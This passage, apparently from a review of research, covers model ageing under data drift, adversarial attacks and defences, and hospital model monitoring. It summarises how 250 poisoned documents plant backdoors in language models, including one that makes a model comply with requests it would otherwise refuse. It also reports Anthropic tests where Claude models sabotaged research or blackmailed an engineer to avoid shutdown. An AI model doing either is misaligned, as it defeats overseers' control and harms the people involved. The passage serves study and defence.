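Performance degraded over time in 91% of the 128 pairs of model and data set. Often the error rose gradually, but some models failed suddenly after a long stable period. On the weather data, a neural network was accurate for about a year before its error rose sharply, while ridge regression stayed accurate for several years with the same training and test data. In other pairs, the median error stayed fairly low while the gap between the better and worse runs widened, which an operator who watched only the median would have missed. Some errors at the hospital and the airports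 rose and fell in a yearly cycle, although the raw data had no seasonal pattern.

A fixed model has the same expected error on every date if the data distribution never changes, so Vela and colleagues' conclusion that ageing is a separate phenomenon from drift can't be literally true. Their comparison does show that the same change in the data can ruin one model and leave another unaffected, so operators cannot judge from the data alone how much harm a change will do.

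The 91% figure does not measure the share of deployed systems that fail, because the 128 pairs are not a sample of deployed systems, and 26 of the 32 data sets cover airports or shares. Models built from decision trees can hardly predict a price above the highest one in their training data, so they are bound to do badly when a share reaches new highs. The paper also sets no threshold for degradation, so a slow rise in error may count the same as a collapse. Even a doubled error may be tolerable, since the models initially accounted for 70% to 90% of the variation in what they predicted, and a model that starts at 90% still accounts for 80% after its squared error doubles. Nobody retrained the simulated models, although many operators would retrain theirs. On the other hand, Vela and colleagues excluded data with gaps or abrupt changes, which real systems encounter.

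### Benchmarks arranged by date

Researchers have built shared test collections for images and text. WILDS (2021) gathered naturally occurring shifts rather than artificial ones, but did not focus on change over time. Wild-Time (2022) arranged its data sets by date. It compares a model's accuracy on the period it was trained on with its average accuracy over later periods. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) reports that performance at sorting scientific papers by subject fell by roughly 20% on later papers, and that methods designed for changing data did little to close the gap.

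Wild-Time uses a single cut-off date for its portraits, 1970. Holzinger and Colletti instead train a model up to every date in turn and test each one on all periods. They use three tasks:

- telling male from female students in 37,921 US high-school portraits from 1905 to 2013
- predicting the star rating of an Amazon review from its text, with 300,000 reviews from 2014 to 2023
- assigning papers from arXiv, an online archive, to seven subjects, with papers from 2000 to 2025.

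The researchers tested frozen pretrained encoders as well as networks trained on these data. Such an encoder has learned from a large outside collection to turn an image or a text into a list of numbers. The researchers leave it unchanged and train only a simple rule on those numbers. One might expect such general features to remain useful after the trends of a period have passed.

The table shows averages over all cut-off years for some of the 21 models that classified portraits. Guessing is right half the time, so the last column shows what share of its lead over guessing each model lost.

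| Model | Accuracy in cut-off year | Accuracy in later years | Points lost | Share of lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional network | 93% | 79% | 14 | 32% |
| Large residual network | 90% | 76% | 14 | 35% |
| Small network with no spatial structure | 69% | 62% | 7 | 37% |
| ConvNeXt-S, frozen | 80% | 71% | 9 | 31% |
| CLIP-B32, frozen | 73% | 64% | 9 | 39% |
| DINOv3-S, frozen | 66% | 58% | 8 | 50% |

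The nine frozen encoders lost 8 to 10 points, compared with 12 to 14 for the convolutional and residual networks. Holzinger and Colletti explain that the networks trained on the portraits pick up sharp details, such as those around the eyes, which separate the classes well in one period but soon stop being useful for this. However, the frozen encoders started at only 66% to 80%, while the convolutional and residual networks started at 87% to 93%. Even in later years, the best frozen encoder was less accurate than the worst of those networks.

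The frozen encoders' smaller losses also partly reflect their lower starting accuracy. Over the longest gaps, every model fell towards the 50% expected from guessing, and a model that starts at 66% can fall only 16 points before reaching that level. Eight of the nine frozen encoders lost a larger share of their lead over guessing than any convolutional or residual network did. The advantage reversed among models trained on data up to 1944, where the frozen encoders lost 21 points on average and the other two groups lost between 16 and 17.

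An encoder that ages slowly on one task may age quickly on another. On the reviews, the frozen encoder DeBERTa-v3 aged least of the 19 models. Its squared error, averaged equally over the five ratings, rose from 0.81 to 0.85. A small transformer trained on the task aged twice as fast, from 0.69 to 0.78, but was still more accurate on later reviews. On the papers, the measure was AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random paper on a subject above a random paper not on it. Most models lost about three percentage points, whether frozen or not, but DeBERTa-v3 lost 6.5, more than all but one of the other 19.

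These replays probably understate ageing, because the encoders were trained on data from long after many of the cut-off dates. Every text model trained on the task used features from RoBERTa, an encoder released in 2019, including models whose labelled papers ended in 2000. A classifier built in 2000 would have had no access to the vocabulary of the next two decades.

### Outdated models and harder data

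In the portrait experiment, the large convolutional network trained up to 1978 was right on 86% of portraits from 1978 and 91% of later ones. The later score was higher because the portraits from 1978 were harder to classify, not because the network improved with age. In other periods, such differences in difficulty can make a model seem to age when it has not.

Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, argue that the usual gap between current and later accuracy mixes the effect of harder data with the effect of the model being out of date. To separate them, they propose dividing a model's accuracy on later periods by the accuracy that the same method reaches when trained on those periods. In their test on the portraits, a model from around 1970 scored 99% on its own period and 77% on later ones, and the ratio was about 90%. Retrained models would therefore have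 scored about 86% on the later periods, so roughly 13 points of the 22-point drop came from harder portraits and 9 from the model being out of date.

Iovine and colleagues go further and suggest that an apparent failure to generalise may often be slow but effective adaptation. The 1970 example supports only the narrower claim that part of the gap is due to harder data, because a model that nobody updates cannot adapt, even slowly. Being out of date mattered more when the task was to recognise land use in satellite images. A model trained on each year's images in turn reached on average only 76% of the accuracy it would have had with up-to-date training.

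They also estimate how long a model lasts. On the satellite images, the same model stayed above 60% of the up-to-date accuracy for about five years, but few operators would accept a 40% loss. The time until the change in accuracy becomes clear, a second measure, was about six years for most methods, which the paper interprets as a common limit. For the one model with yearly figures, however, eight of the ten values are 7, which the paper records when no clear change appeared within the six years tested. The average therefore mostly reflects the length of the test.

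### What replays leave out

Replaying past data lets researchers compare two models, or two retraining schedules, on the same history, which operators of live systems cannot do. Rahman and Tabassum (2026) did this in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, using 1.35 million loans issued between 2007 and 2018. A model trained on loans from before 2010 and never updated averaged an AUROC of 0.608 at predicting defaults over the next nine years. Retraining every year on the previous three years of loans raised the average to 0.661. A policy that retrained the model once and adjusted its predicted probabilities twice reached 0.641.

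The gain from retraining depends on labels that a lender would not yet have. At the start of 2015, the replay trains on the final outcomes of loans issued in 2014, although many of those borrowers could still default after that date. The cheaper policy also benefits from hindsight, because Rahman and Tabassum chose its thresholds after trying 69 settings on the same nine years. As usual in lending, the records do not show whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

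A replay cannot show how people would have responded to the model, because the model was not in use when they acted. It leaves out gaming and any effect of the predictions themselves. The same limitation applies to a silent trial, in which a hospital runs a model on new cases but hides the results from staff. Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026) note in *High Time for Pathology AI* that such a trial tests the model under live conditions but cannot show its effect on doctors' decisions or patients' health.

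### Language models and new text

Companies train language models largely on web text, which also changes. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained a separate model with 411 million parameters on each year of three large collections that begin in 2013, and tested it on the other years. They subtracted the prediction error of a model trained on the test year from each model's error, which corrects for some years being harder to predict, much as Iovine's ratio does. The remaining error grew smoothly with the distance between the training and test years. It was larger when models trained on older text predicted newer text than the other way round. The data changed partly because Common Crawl, the archive from which all three collections come, widened its coverage in 2017, and the number of websites in the collections doubled or tripled.

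A model's performance on a task does not always fall over time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did worse on later years when predicting which papers a scientific text cites, but better on later years when answering questions about news. In both cases, the latest year's score was the best single predictor of the next year's. Thomas and colleagues confirmed this with 19 open models and 12 dated data sets. Predicting the next year's score from the latest year's alone, instead of from the average of all past years, reduced the error by about a third. Choosing between models by their recent scores also halves, approximately, the chance of picking one that turns out more than two points worse than the best.

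A model's training cut-off is less sharp than the term suggests. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tests models on dated events and finds that one model can have several partial cut-offs, and that the date its maker declares can be wrong by months or even years. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), accuracy on current medical guidelines fell roughly in a straight line with the guideline's year, with no sudden drop at the cut-off. A plausible reason is that fewer texts discuss a recent guideline than an old one.

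Some apparent ageing may also come from the wording of the test. Models often do better on questions from before their training cut-off because the training data contained those questions or the texts behind them. *Test of Time* (2025) reports that eight leading models showed no decline over 26 months when a language model wrote the questions from research papers. Rewording questions that had shown a decline, while keeping their solutions the same, also removed the decline. A fall in accuracy after the cut-off is therefore weak evidence that a model has become less able to solve new problems, although the model cannot know about later events.

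### Keeping language models up to date

In *Temporal Generalization*, Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) compared a news model trained once, in January 2012, with one updated every month. On later news, the old model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next word, was about 30% higher. Because updates take a lot of resources, they tested whether they could predict a better model from earlier versions, either by averaging their parameters or by continuing the direction in which the parameters had moved. On text and image tasks, no method consistently did better than using the latest version, and sometimes the best step was backwards, towards the older parameters.

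The usual alternative to retraining from scratch is continued pretraining, in which a finished model trains further on recent text. According to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a 2022 study found that continued pretraining recovered only part of the lost performance across eight tasks. Researchers feared "catastrophic forgetting", in which new training destroys old knowledge.

Öncel, Ali and colleagues reported more encouraging results in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026). They trained six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on web pages collected after each model's cut-off. Five of the six then did better on questions about news from after the cut-off, and five did better on older news. No model's average score on 13 general tests changed by more than one percentage point. Forgetting was probably mild because only 30% to 40% of the web addresses in each new collection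 were new, so the training also covered much of the older web.

The averages combine changes in both directions. On true-or-false questions about recent news, the model with the largest gain, OLMo2-7B, changed 25% of its answers from wrong to right and 13% from right to wrong. Guessing accounts for some of these changes, since a model that guessed at random each time would change 25% of its answers in each direction. The gains varied widely between models. They tended to be smaller in models that had already trained on more text relative to their size, and the smallest Llama model got slightly worse.

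### Behaviour in unfamiliar situations

Developers also train language models to behave well, and users then put the models in situations that the training did not cover, which is a distribution shift. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied a case in which such training had not carried over. The behavioural training of the company's Claude 4 models consisted almost entirely of chats in which the model had no tools. In fictional tests that gave them tools and a reason to misuse them, the models sometimes sabotaged research or blackmailed an engineer to prevent their own shutdown.

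The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three such tests after different kinds of further training. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Further training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more explicit ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
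| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | 1% or less |

In the advice data, the model only chats with a user and never has to act, so the examples are much less like the tests. Yet they worked as well as 28 times as much data on dilemmas similar to those in the tests. The more important difference was in a separate automated audit for many other kinds of misconduct. Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misconduct there, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result.

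The advice worked because of its quality. Claude had revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this revision, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

Two other kinds of training improved behavior in situations they did not cover. Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about well-behaved AI systems, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning. Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the chat exercises helped a little, although no exercise required the tools.

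A related experiment suggests why examples of good conduct are not enough. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave both the same behavioural training. The models could still end up with different values in new situations. As in the impossibility arguments, the same examples fit more than one rule, and the earlier documents influenced which rule each model learned.

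Kutasov and colleagues do not fully understand why some of their methods work, and they tested them only on Anthropic's models. They also warn against relying on a good score in a test that resembles a model's training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like those in the tests, and it almost never resorted to blackmail in them. In situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such dilemmas.

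## Experiments on attacks and defences

Replaying old data involves no opponent, so researchers simulate attacks to learn what an attacker could do. They search for inputs or training examples that make a model fail, and count how often they succeed. Most of this work concerns image classifiers, because a small change to a picture is easy to define and measure.

### Small changes that fool a classifier

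In 2013, Biggio and colleagues used optimisation to get malicious inputs past neural networks and other common classifiers. Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers. They called an input an "adversarial example" if a person cannot tell it from an ordinary one but the model gets it wrong. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial that Biggio co-wrote, recounts Szegedy's first explanation, that every layer of a network can enlarge a change to its input. If each of ten layers can double a change, the whole network may enlarge it up to 1,024 times.

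In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues gave the simpler explanation that even a linear rule has this weakness if it has enough inputs. A picture from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1. Suppose a rule adds half of them, subtracts the other half, and answers "cat" if the total is positive. If the values vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, the total is typically about 14 away from zero.

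To lower the total, an attacker reduces every value that the rule adds and raises every value that it subtracts. If each value changes by 2/255, or two steps on the usual brightness scale, each change lowers the total by only 0.008. Together they lower it by 24, which overturns about 92% of the "cat" answers. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the total by 0.4. This is why small harmful changes are easy to compute but hardly ever occur by chance.

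The attacker's effect grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the typical total grows only with the square root of that number. For a rule with ten inputs, the typical total would be 0.8, and the attacker could change it by less than 0.1.

For small changes to its input, a neural network behaves roughly like a linear rule. The gradient, which measures how fast the loss rises as each input value changes, serves as the rule's weights. Goodfellow's attack calculates the gradient once and moves every value by the full permitted amount in the direction that raises the loss. Stronger attacks take several smaller steps, recalculate the gradient after each one, and pull back any value that has gone beyond the limit.

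Researchers still disagree about why the weakness is so hard to remove. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) suggest that networks assign each class far too much of the space of possible images. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network gave it a probability above 90% of being, say, a cat. By one measure, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real pictures of one class varied in about ten. A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every picture, so a small change to any picture can make the network classify it as a cat.

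Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had classes with fewer dimensions, as this explanation predicts. However, the search began with noise, which already varies in every direction, so the high figure partly restates the fact that any noise image is close to any class. The correlation also doesn't prove that reducing the dimensions would make a network robust.

### Adversarial training

The standard defence is to attack the model during training. Ordinary training looks for the parameters w with the smallest average loss on the examples. Adversarial training, in the form that Madry and colleagues published in 2018, looks for the w that minimises

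(1/n) Σ max L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ + δ, w)),

where the maximum is over every permitted change δ to example i. The inner problem belongs to the attacker, who looks for the most harmful change to each example given the current model. The outer problem belongs to the defender, who adjusts the model to do well on the examples after those changes.

For a linear rule, the maximum has an exact formula, because the worst change moves every value by the full amount, as in the cat example. For a neural network, an attack program has to search for the maximum. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use a common set-up in which each value may change by up to 8/255 and the program takes ten steps of 2/255. With this search, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as usual.

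Adversarial training gives no guarantee, because the program may miss the worst change. Developers therefore have to attack the finished model to see how well the training worked.

### Robust and certified accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every change an attacker is allowed to make. In practice, testers count an image as robust if their attacks fail on it. *RobustBench* (Croce and colleagues, 2021) ranks image classifiers using AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

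*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the models in this ranking with undefended ones. The table gives the most robust model in each category. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. "Distance" is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

| Data set | Permitted change | Best undefended model, no attack | Most robust model, no attack | Most robust model, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
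| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | distance 0.5 | 99.5% | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per value | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per value | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% |

Adversarial training clearly helps. Salvatore and colleagues tested an ordinary network whose accuracy was 94.8% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 0% under attack. But even the best defended model still fails on a quarter of these images after changes of at most eight brightness steps. When Bunzel made the comparison in July 2026, the newest model in the ranking dated from 2024, so the ranking may miss later progress.

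Certified accuracy is a stricter measure that counts an image only if the model classifies it correctly and a proof shows that no change within a given distance would alter that classification. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports some of the best recent results for networks whose outputs can never change by more than their inputs do. For these networks, the gap between the two highest scores gives a certified distance after a single run.

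| Data set | Certified distance | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.14 | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.42 | 63.6% | 28.3% |
| ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

These distances are small. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 moves it by a distance of 1.74, four times the largest certified distance for that data set. The fairest comparison between the two tables is for CIFAR-10 at a distance of about one half, where the best accuracy under attack is 87% and the certified accuracy is 56%, though these figures come from different models. For any single model, the true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack.

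Randomised smoothing had already reached 37% certified accuracy on ImageNet at distance 1.0 in 2019. However, its certificates are slow to compute and have a small chance of being wrong, whereas LipNeXt's are immediate and certain.

None of the certified networks in the second table is a transformer, the architecture of today's language models. There is no limit on how much a standard transformer's attention layers can enlarge a change in their input. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those for other image networks.

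### What robustness costs

In the first table, the most robust models are between 4 and 21 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than the best undefended ones. Part of this gap arises because the best undefended models often have a different design and more training data. Bunzel therefore also matched almost every robust model with an undefended one of the same or a similar design. At the usual limits per value, the robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of the matches were approximate. With exact matches alone, the gap on CIFAR-100 falls to 14 points. Only a few robust models did better than their counterparts, and by less than half a point.

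Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Suppose, for example, that one feature is +1 or −1 and agrees with the correct label 95% of the time. Another thousand features each average 0.1 for one label and −0.1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of each of these features matches the label only 54% of the time, but the sign of their average matches it 99.9% of the time, so ordinary training will rely on them.

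An attacker who can change every feature by 0.2 reverses all the weak features, and a rule that relies on their average is then right 0.1% of the time. An attacker can remove all the information in the weak features by changing them by only 0.1, so no rule can be right more than 95% of the time under attack. A rule that uses only the strong feature reaches 95%, but loses about five percentage points of accuracy when nobody attacks.

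Whether photographs are like this is an empirical question. People recognise photographs accurately and resist most of these attacks, so the current loss of accuracy may be larger than necessary.

### More data and larger models

Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of synthetic CIFAR-10 images and fitted curves to the results. They used the curves to choose a better balance between model size and data. Their best model, trained on 300 million synthetic images, reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, three percentage points above the previous record.

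The curves also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. This prediction extends the curves by more than eight powers of ten and assumes that training methods stay the same, so it is more useful as evidence against relying on scale alone than as a forecast of what researchers will achieve.

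The team then showed people the attacked pictures that had fooled their best model. From this small test, they estimate that people agree with the original label on only about 90% of attacked pictures. In the rest, the attack had changed the tiny picture so much that the label no longer fitted. The best model's 75% on this benchmark should therefore be compared with a human score of about 90%, rather than with 100%.

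More data also helps certified networks. When Hu and colleagues added synthetic images to the training set of one CIFAR-10 model, its certified accuracy at distance 0.42 rose from 43% to 55%. Without the extra images, making the network four times as large raised its ordinary accuracy but lowered its certified accuracy at that distance.

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image models on changes that people can see, such as patterned masks, added objects and artistic styles. The models' training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Ten times as much data lowered the share of successful attacks by about 3 percentage points, and ten times as many parameters lowered it by about 13. These estimates partly reflect the same improvement, because the larger models also tended to have more data. Data quality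 mattered too. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on a carefully selected collection and failed on 10% of the attacked images, slightly fewer than models trained on about 155 times as much data.

The changes in this study were not tailored to each model, so the results measure how well models handle unusual pictures more than how well they resist a determined attacker. Six people who classified pictures with one of the masks applied were right more than 93% of the time at every level of difficulty.

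*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025) found that, in every model it studied, extra computing power helped attackers more than adversarial training helped defenders. It also found signs that larger models might eventually give defenders the advantage.

### Why old attacks make defences look strong

Salvatore and colleagues note that measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound. Suppose one attack fools a model on 30 of 100 images, and a second fools it on 25, including 10 on which the first attack failed. Measured robust accuracy falls from 70% to 60%, and a third attack may lower it again.

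A defence can also stop a particular attack without making the model any more robust. Suppose a defender rounds every colour value to the nearest tenth before passing the picture to the cat rule. A tiny change to the picture then usually has no effect on the total, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction to an attack that follows it. The defence looks nearly perfect when tested with that attack.

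An attacker who knows about the rounding can calculate the gradient as if there were no rounding. If the attacker can change each value by at most 8/255, or about 0.031, then about 31% of the values are close enough to a rounding threshold to be pushed across it in the desired direction. Each of these values then jumps by 0.1. On average, the total moves as far as it would have without the defence.

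In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on hiding or distorting the gradient. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, using adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence.

As with any test set from the past, a score on a collection of old attacks predicts future performance only if future attacks resemble the old ones, and attackers have a strong incentive to change their methods. Even a strong standard test can become outdated as developers adjust their defences to pass it. *RobustBench* therefore also accepts results from adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack's output suggests that it has overestimated a model's robustness.

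In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that 12 published defences for language models also failed under adaptive testing. Most failed more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported failure rates near zero for most of them.

One successful attack is enough to prove that a defence fails under its stated threat model, and anyone can check the result by repeating the attack. Failed attacks, however many, can't prove that a defence holds, because a later attack may be better. Proving that requires a certificate, which is valid only within its limits.

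A successful attack in the laboratory doesn't show that real attackers will make the effort. Researchers often have full access to the model and plenty of computing time, and they accept limits on pixel changes, such as 8/255, that matter little to a criminal. The spammers who put a coloured rectangle over explicit images didn't need their changes to be invisible.

### Poisoning a language model

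Developers train language models on text from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. Earlier poisoning experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. This assumption suggested that larger models would be harder to poison, because they usually train on more text and the attacker would need more documents.

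Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model normally received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and some of the smaller ones received half or twice as much. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text and repeated each combination three times, for a total of 72 training runs.

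The documents were meant to plant a harmless backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after a certain trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured the effect by comparing the perplexity of the model's text with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 indicated clearly degraded text.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, and perplexity rose by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data.

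This is consistent with the theory of malicious noise, in which the attacker needs a certain share of the data because genuine examples oppose the false ones. The attacker who wanted a filter to misjudge Portuguese mail needed 476 false messages because there were 476 genuine ones. If the trigger phrase never occurs in ordinary text, no amount of clean data contradicts the poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any diluting effect of the extra clean text.

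Further experiments gave similar results. The researchers resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even though their share of the data varied from 0.1% to 5%. During fine-tuning, the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, they planted a backdoor that made a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on this attack.

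Existing guarantees would be expensive to apply here. In Levine and Feizi's method, separately trained models vote on the answer, and the result is guaranteed to withstand 250 added documents only if the winning answer leads by more than 500 votes. A developer would therefore have to train more than 500 language models, each on less than 0.2% of the text.

The study doesn't establish that 250 documents could compromise a commercial model. Its largest model had 13 billion parameters, and many commercial models are much larger. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and a backdoor that makes a model take harmful actions in particular situations might need more examples. In the language-switching experiment, continued training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples.

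Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive later safety training, and they call earlier evidence on this inconclusive. One 2024 study found that gibberish backdoors survived in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Another found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but those backdoors had not been planted during pretraining.

The researchers also put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves. A real attacker would have to publish the documents where a developer would collect them and get them past the developer's filters, without knowing which ones ended up in the training set.

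## Records of drift in systems in use

The experiments described so far used models that nobody relied on. Most published records of models in daily use come from hospitals, which document each patient's outcome and can compare it with the model's prediction. Unlike replays, these records include the effects of software changes and of staff acting on the predictions, which makes the records harder to interpret.

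### Four hospital systems that nobody updated

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four prediction systems at a large healthcare organisation for their first 18 to 24 months in use. System A predicts whether a ward patient will need intensive care within 24 hours. System B predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. System C supports diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and System D uses CT and MR scans to predict complications within 30 days. Together they made about 1.8 million predictions in that period, and nobody retrained them or changed their alert thresholds.

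The study reports AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients, and the calibration slope, which measures whether its probabilities are too extreme. The slope is the number b in the line that best fits

log(actual odds) = a + b × log(predicted odds),

where the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Suppose a model gives one group of patients a 10% risk and another a 50% risk. The predicted odds are 1/9 and 1, so they differ by a factor of 9. If 12% of the first group and 39% of the second turn out to need intensive care, the actual odds differ by a factor of only 4.7. The slope is then log 4.7 / log 9, or about 0.7. The ideal value is 1. In this example the model still ranks the two groups correctly, but it understates the low risk and overstates the high one. AUROC can't reveal such errors because it depends only on the order of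 the predictions.

In the table, "early" means the first six months of use and "later" means everything after that.

| System | AUROC before use | Early | Later | Slope before use | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (intensive care) | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B (sepsis) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C (diagnosis) | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
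| D (scans) | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

In Systems A and B, AUROC hardly moved in the first six months, while the slope fell by 0.13. A hospital that watched only AUROC would have noticed the problem late. System D, by contrast, lost the most AUROC of the four, and its slope stayed closest to 1.

Some of the early decline may not be due to ageing, because moving a model from research data to a live system can change how its inputs are recorded and when they arrive (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022, *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*). The further decline from early to later use is better evidence of ageing, and in Systems A and B it accounts for more than half of the total decline.

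Kopanitsa then looked for changes that accompanied the falling slope. In System A, the strongest association was with missing inputs, such as recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. When the share of missing inputs was one standard deviation higher, the slope was 0.42 standard deviations lower. In the other systems, it was 0.21 to 0.38 lower. The figure for changes in patient demographics was at most 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero. Late data also accompanied a lower slope in every system except C, where the link was unclear. The patients may therefore have changed less than the way the hospital recorded them. This is useful because an operator can count missing inputs immediately, whereas the correct labels took up to eight weeks to arrive.

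These are only associations. Each system has about two dozen monthly values, and two quantities that both change steadily over two years will correlate even if neither affects the other. The study has a single author and covers one organisation, and because the systems are anonymous, nobody else can check the results at other hospitals that use the same systems. It also excluded systems that had been retrained often or had their thresholds changed, so its findings apply better to neglected models than to maintained ones.

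Davis and colleagues tracked two models in use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and found less decline. A model that predicts readmission showed no clear trend for two and a half years. In the last year of the roughly four-year study, patients may have returned less often than predicted, which could mean that the model had become less accurate or that care had improved. The other model predicts suicidal behaviour. For about a year, staff had to screen 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 the number rose to 136 because the hospital had started using the model on a much broader group of patients, though it was 22 among patients like the original ones.

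### Failure to transfer and ageing

Epic Systems has about 41% of the US inpatient market for record-keeping software and also supplies hospitals with ready-made prediction models. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 independent evaluations of these models, covering more than 2.3 million patients.

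| What the model predicts | AUROC reported by Epic | Independent average | Range in independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

The gaps between Epic's figures and the independent averages don't show that the models aged, because detecting ageing requires measuring a model repeatedly in the same place. A model that does well in one hospital and badly in another over the same period has failed to transfer, and that pattern is clear in this evidence. In one study of the sepsis model at nine hospitals in a single network, AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. In another study, of the deterioration model at seven hospitals, it ranged from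 0.72 to 0.85. Both spreads are wider than the loss of 0.02 to 0.07 that Kopanitsa measured over time.

Some of the variation comes from differences between patients. The end-of-life model reached 0.82 among older adults in general but only 0.71 to 0.73 among cancer patients, who are harder to rank because most are seriously ill. Patel and colleagues list drift over time as one possible cause of the gaps, along with overfitting and differences in patients and in how hospitals set up the models.

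*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), the best-known evaluation of the sepsis model, found an AUROC of 0.63 over 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Those stays began between December 2018 and October 2019, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic had released the model only in 2018, so it had not been in use for long, although its training data were older. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the Michigan team considers imprecise. Part of the gap between Epic's results and Michigan's therefore comes from labeling sepsis differently, rather than from changes over time or differences between hospitals.

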